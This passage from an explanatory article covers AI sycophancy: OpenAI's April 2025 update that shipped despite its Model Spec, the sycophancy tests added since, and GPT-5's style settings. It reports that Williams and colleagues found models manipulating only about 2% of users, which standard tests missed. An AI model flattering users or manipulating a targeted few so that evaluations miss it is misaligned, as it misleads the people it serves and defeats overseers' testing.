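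OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the update went out anyway because no launch test measured whether the model complied. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to those tests. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which would stop user approval from overruling the expert testers again. GPT-5's lower scores suggest that the new tests had some effect. Williams and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, though, because standard tests missed models that manipulated only a few users. A random sample of real conversations, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, covers what people ask but would include few examples of a behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

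These restraints may help explain why none of the 54 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey was as sycophantic as their deliberately sycophantic chatbot. Ratings have brought providers little traffic directly, so OpenAI could risk lower satisfaction with GPT-5 more easily than a provider that depended on a router for its traffic.

OpenAI has since given users more control over style. GPT-5 launched with four optional personalities, including a cynic and a listener, and OpenAI says all four met its internal standard for sycophancy. In December 2025 it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. If warmth is most of what people missed in GPT-4o, a provider can offer it without agreeing with users' factual errors.
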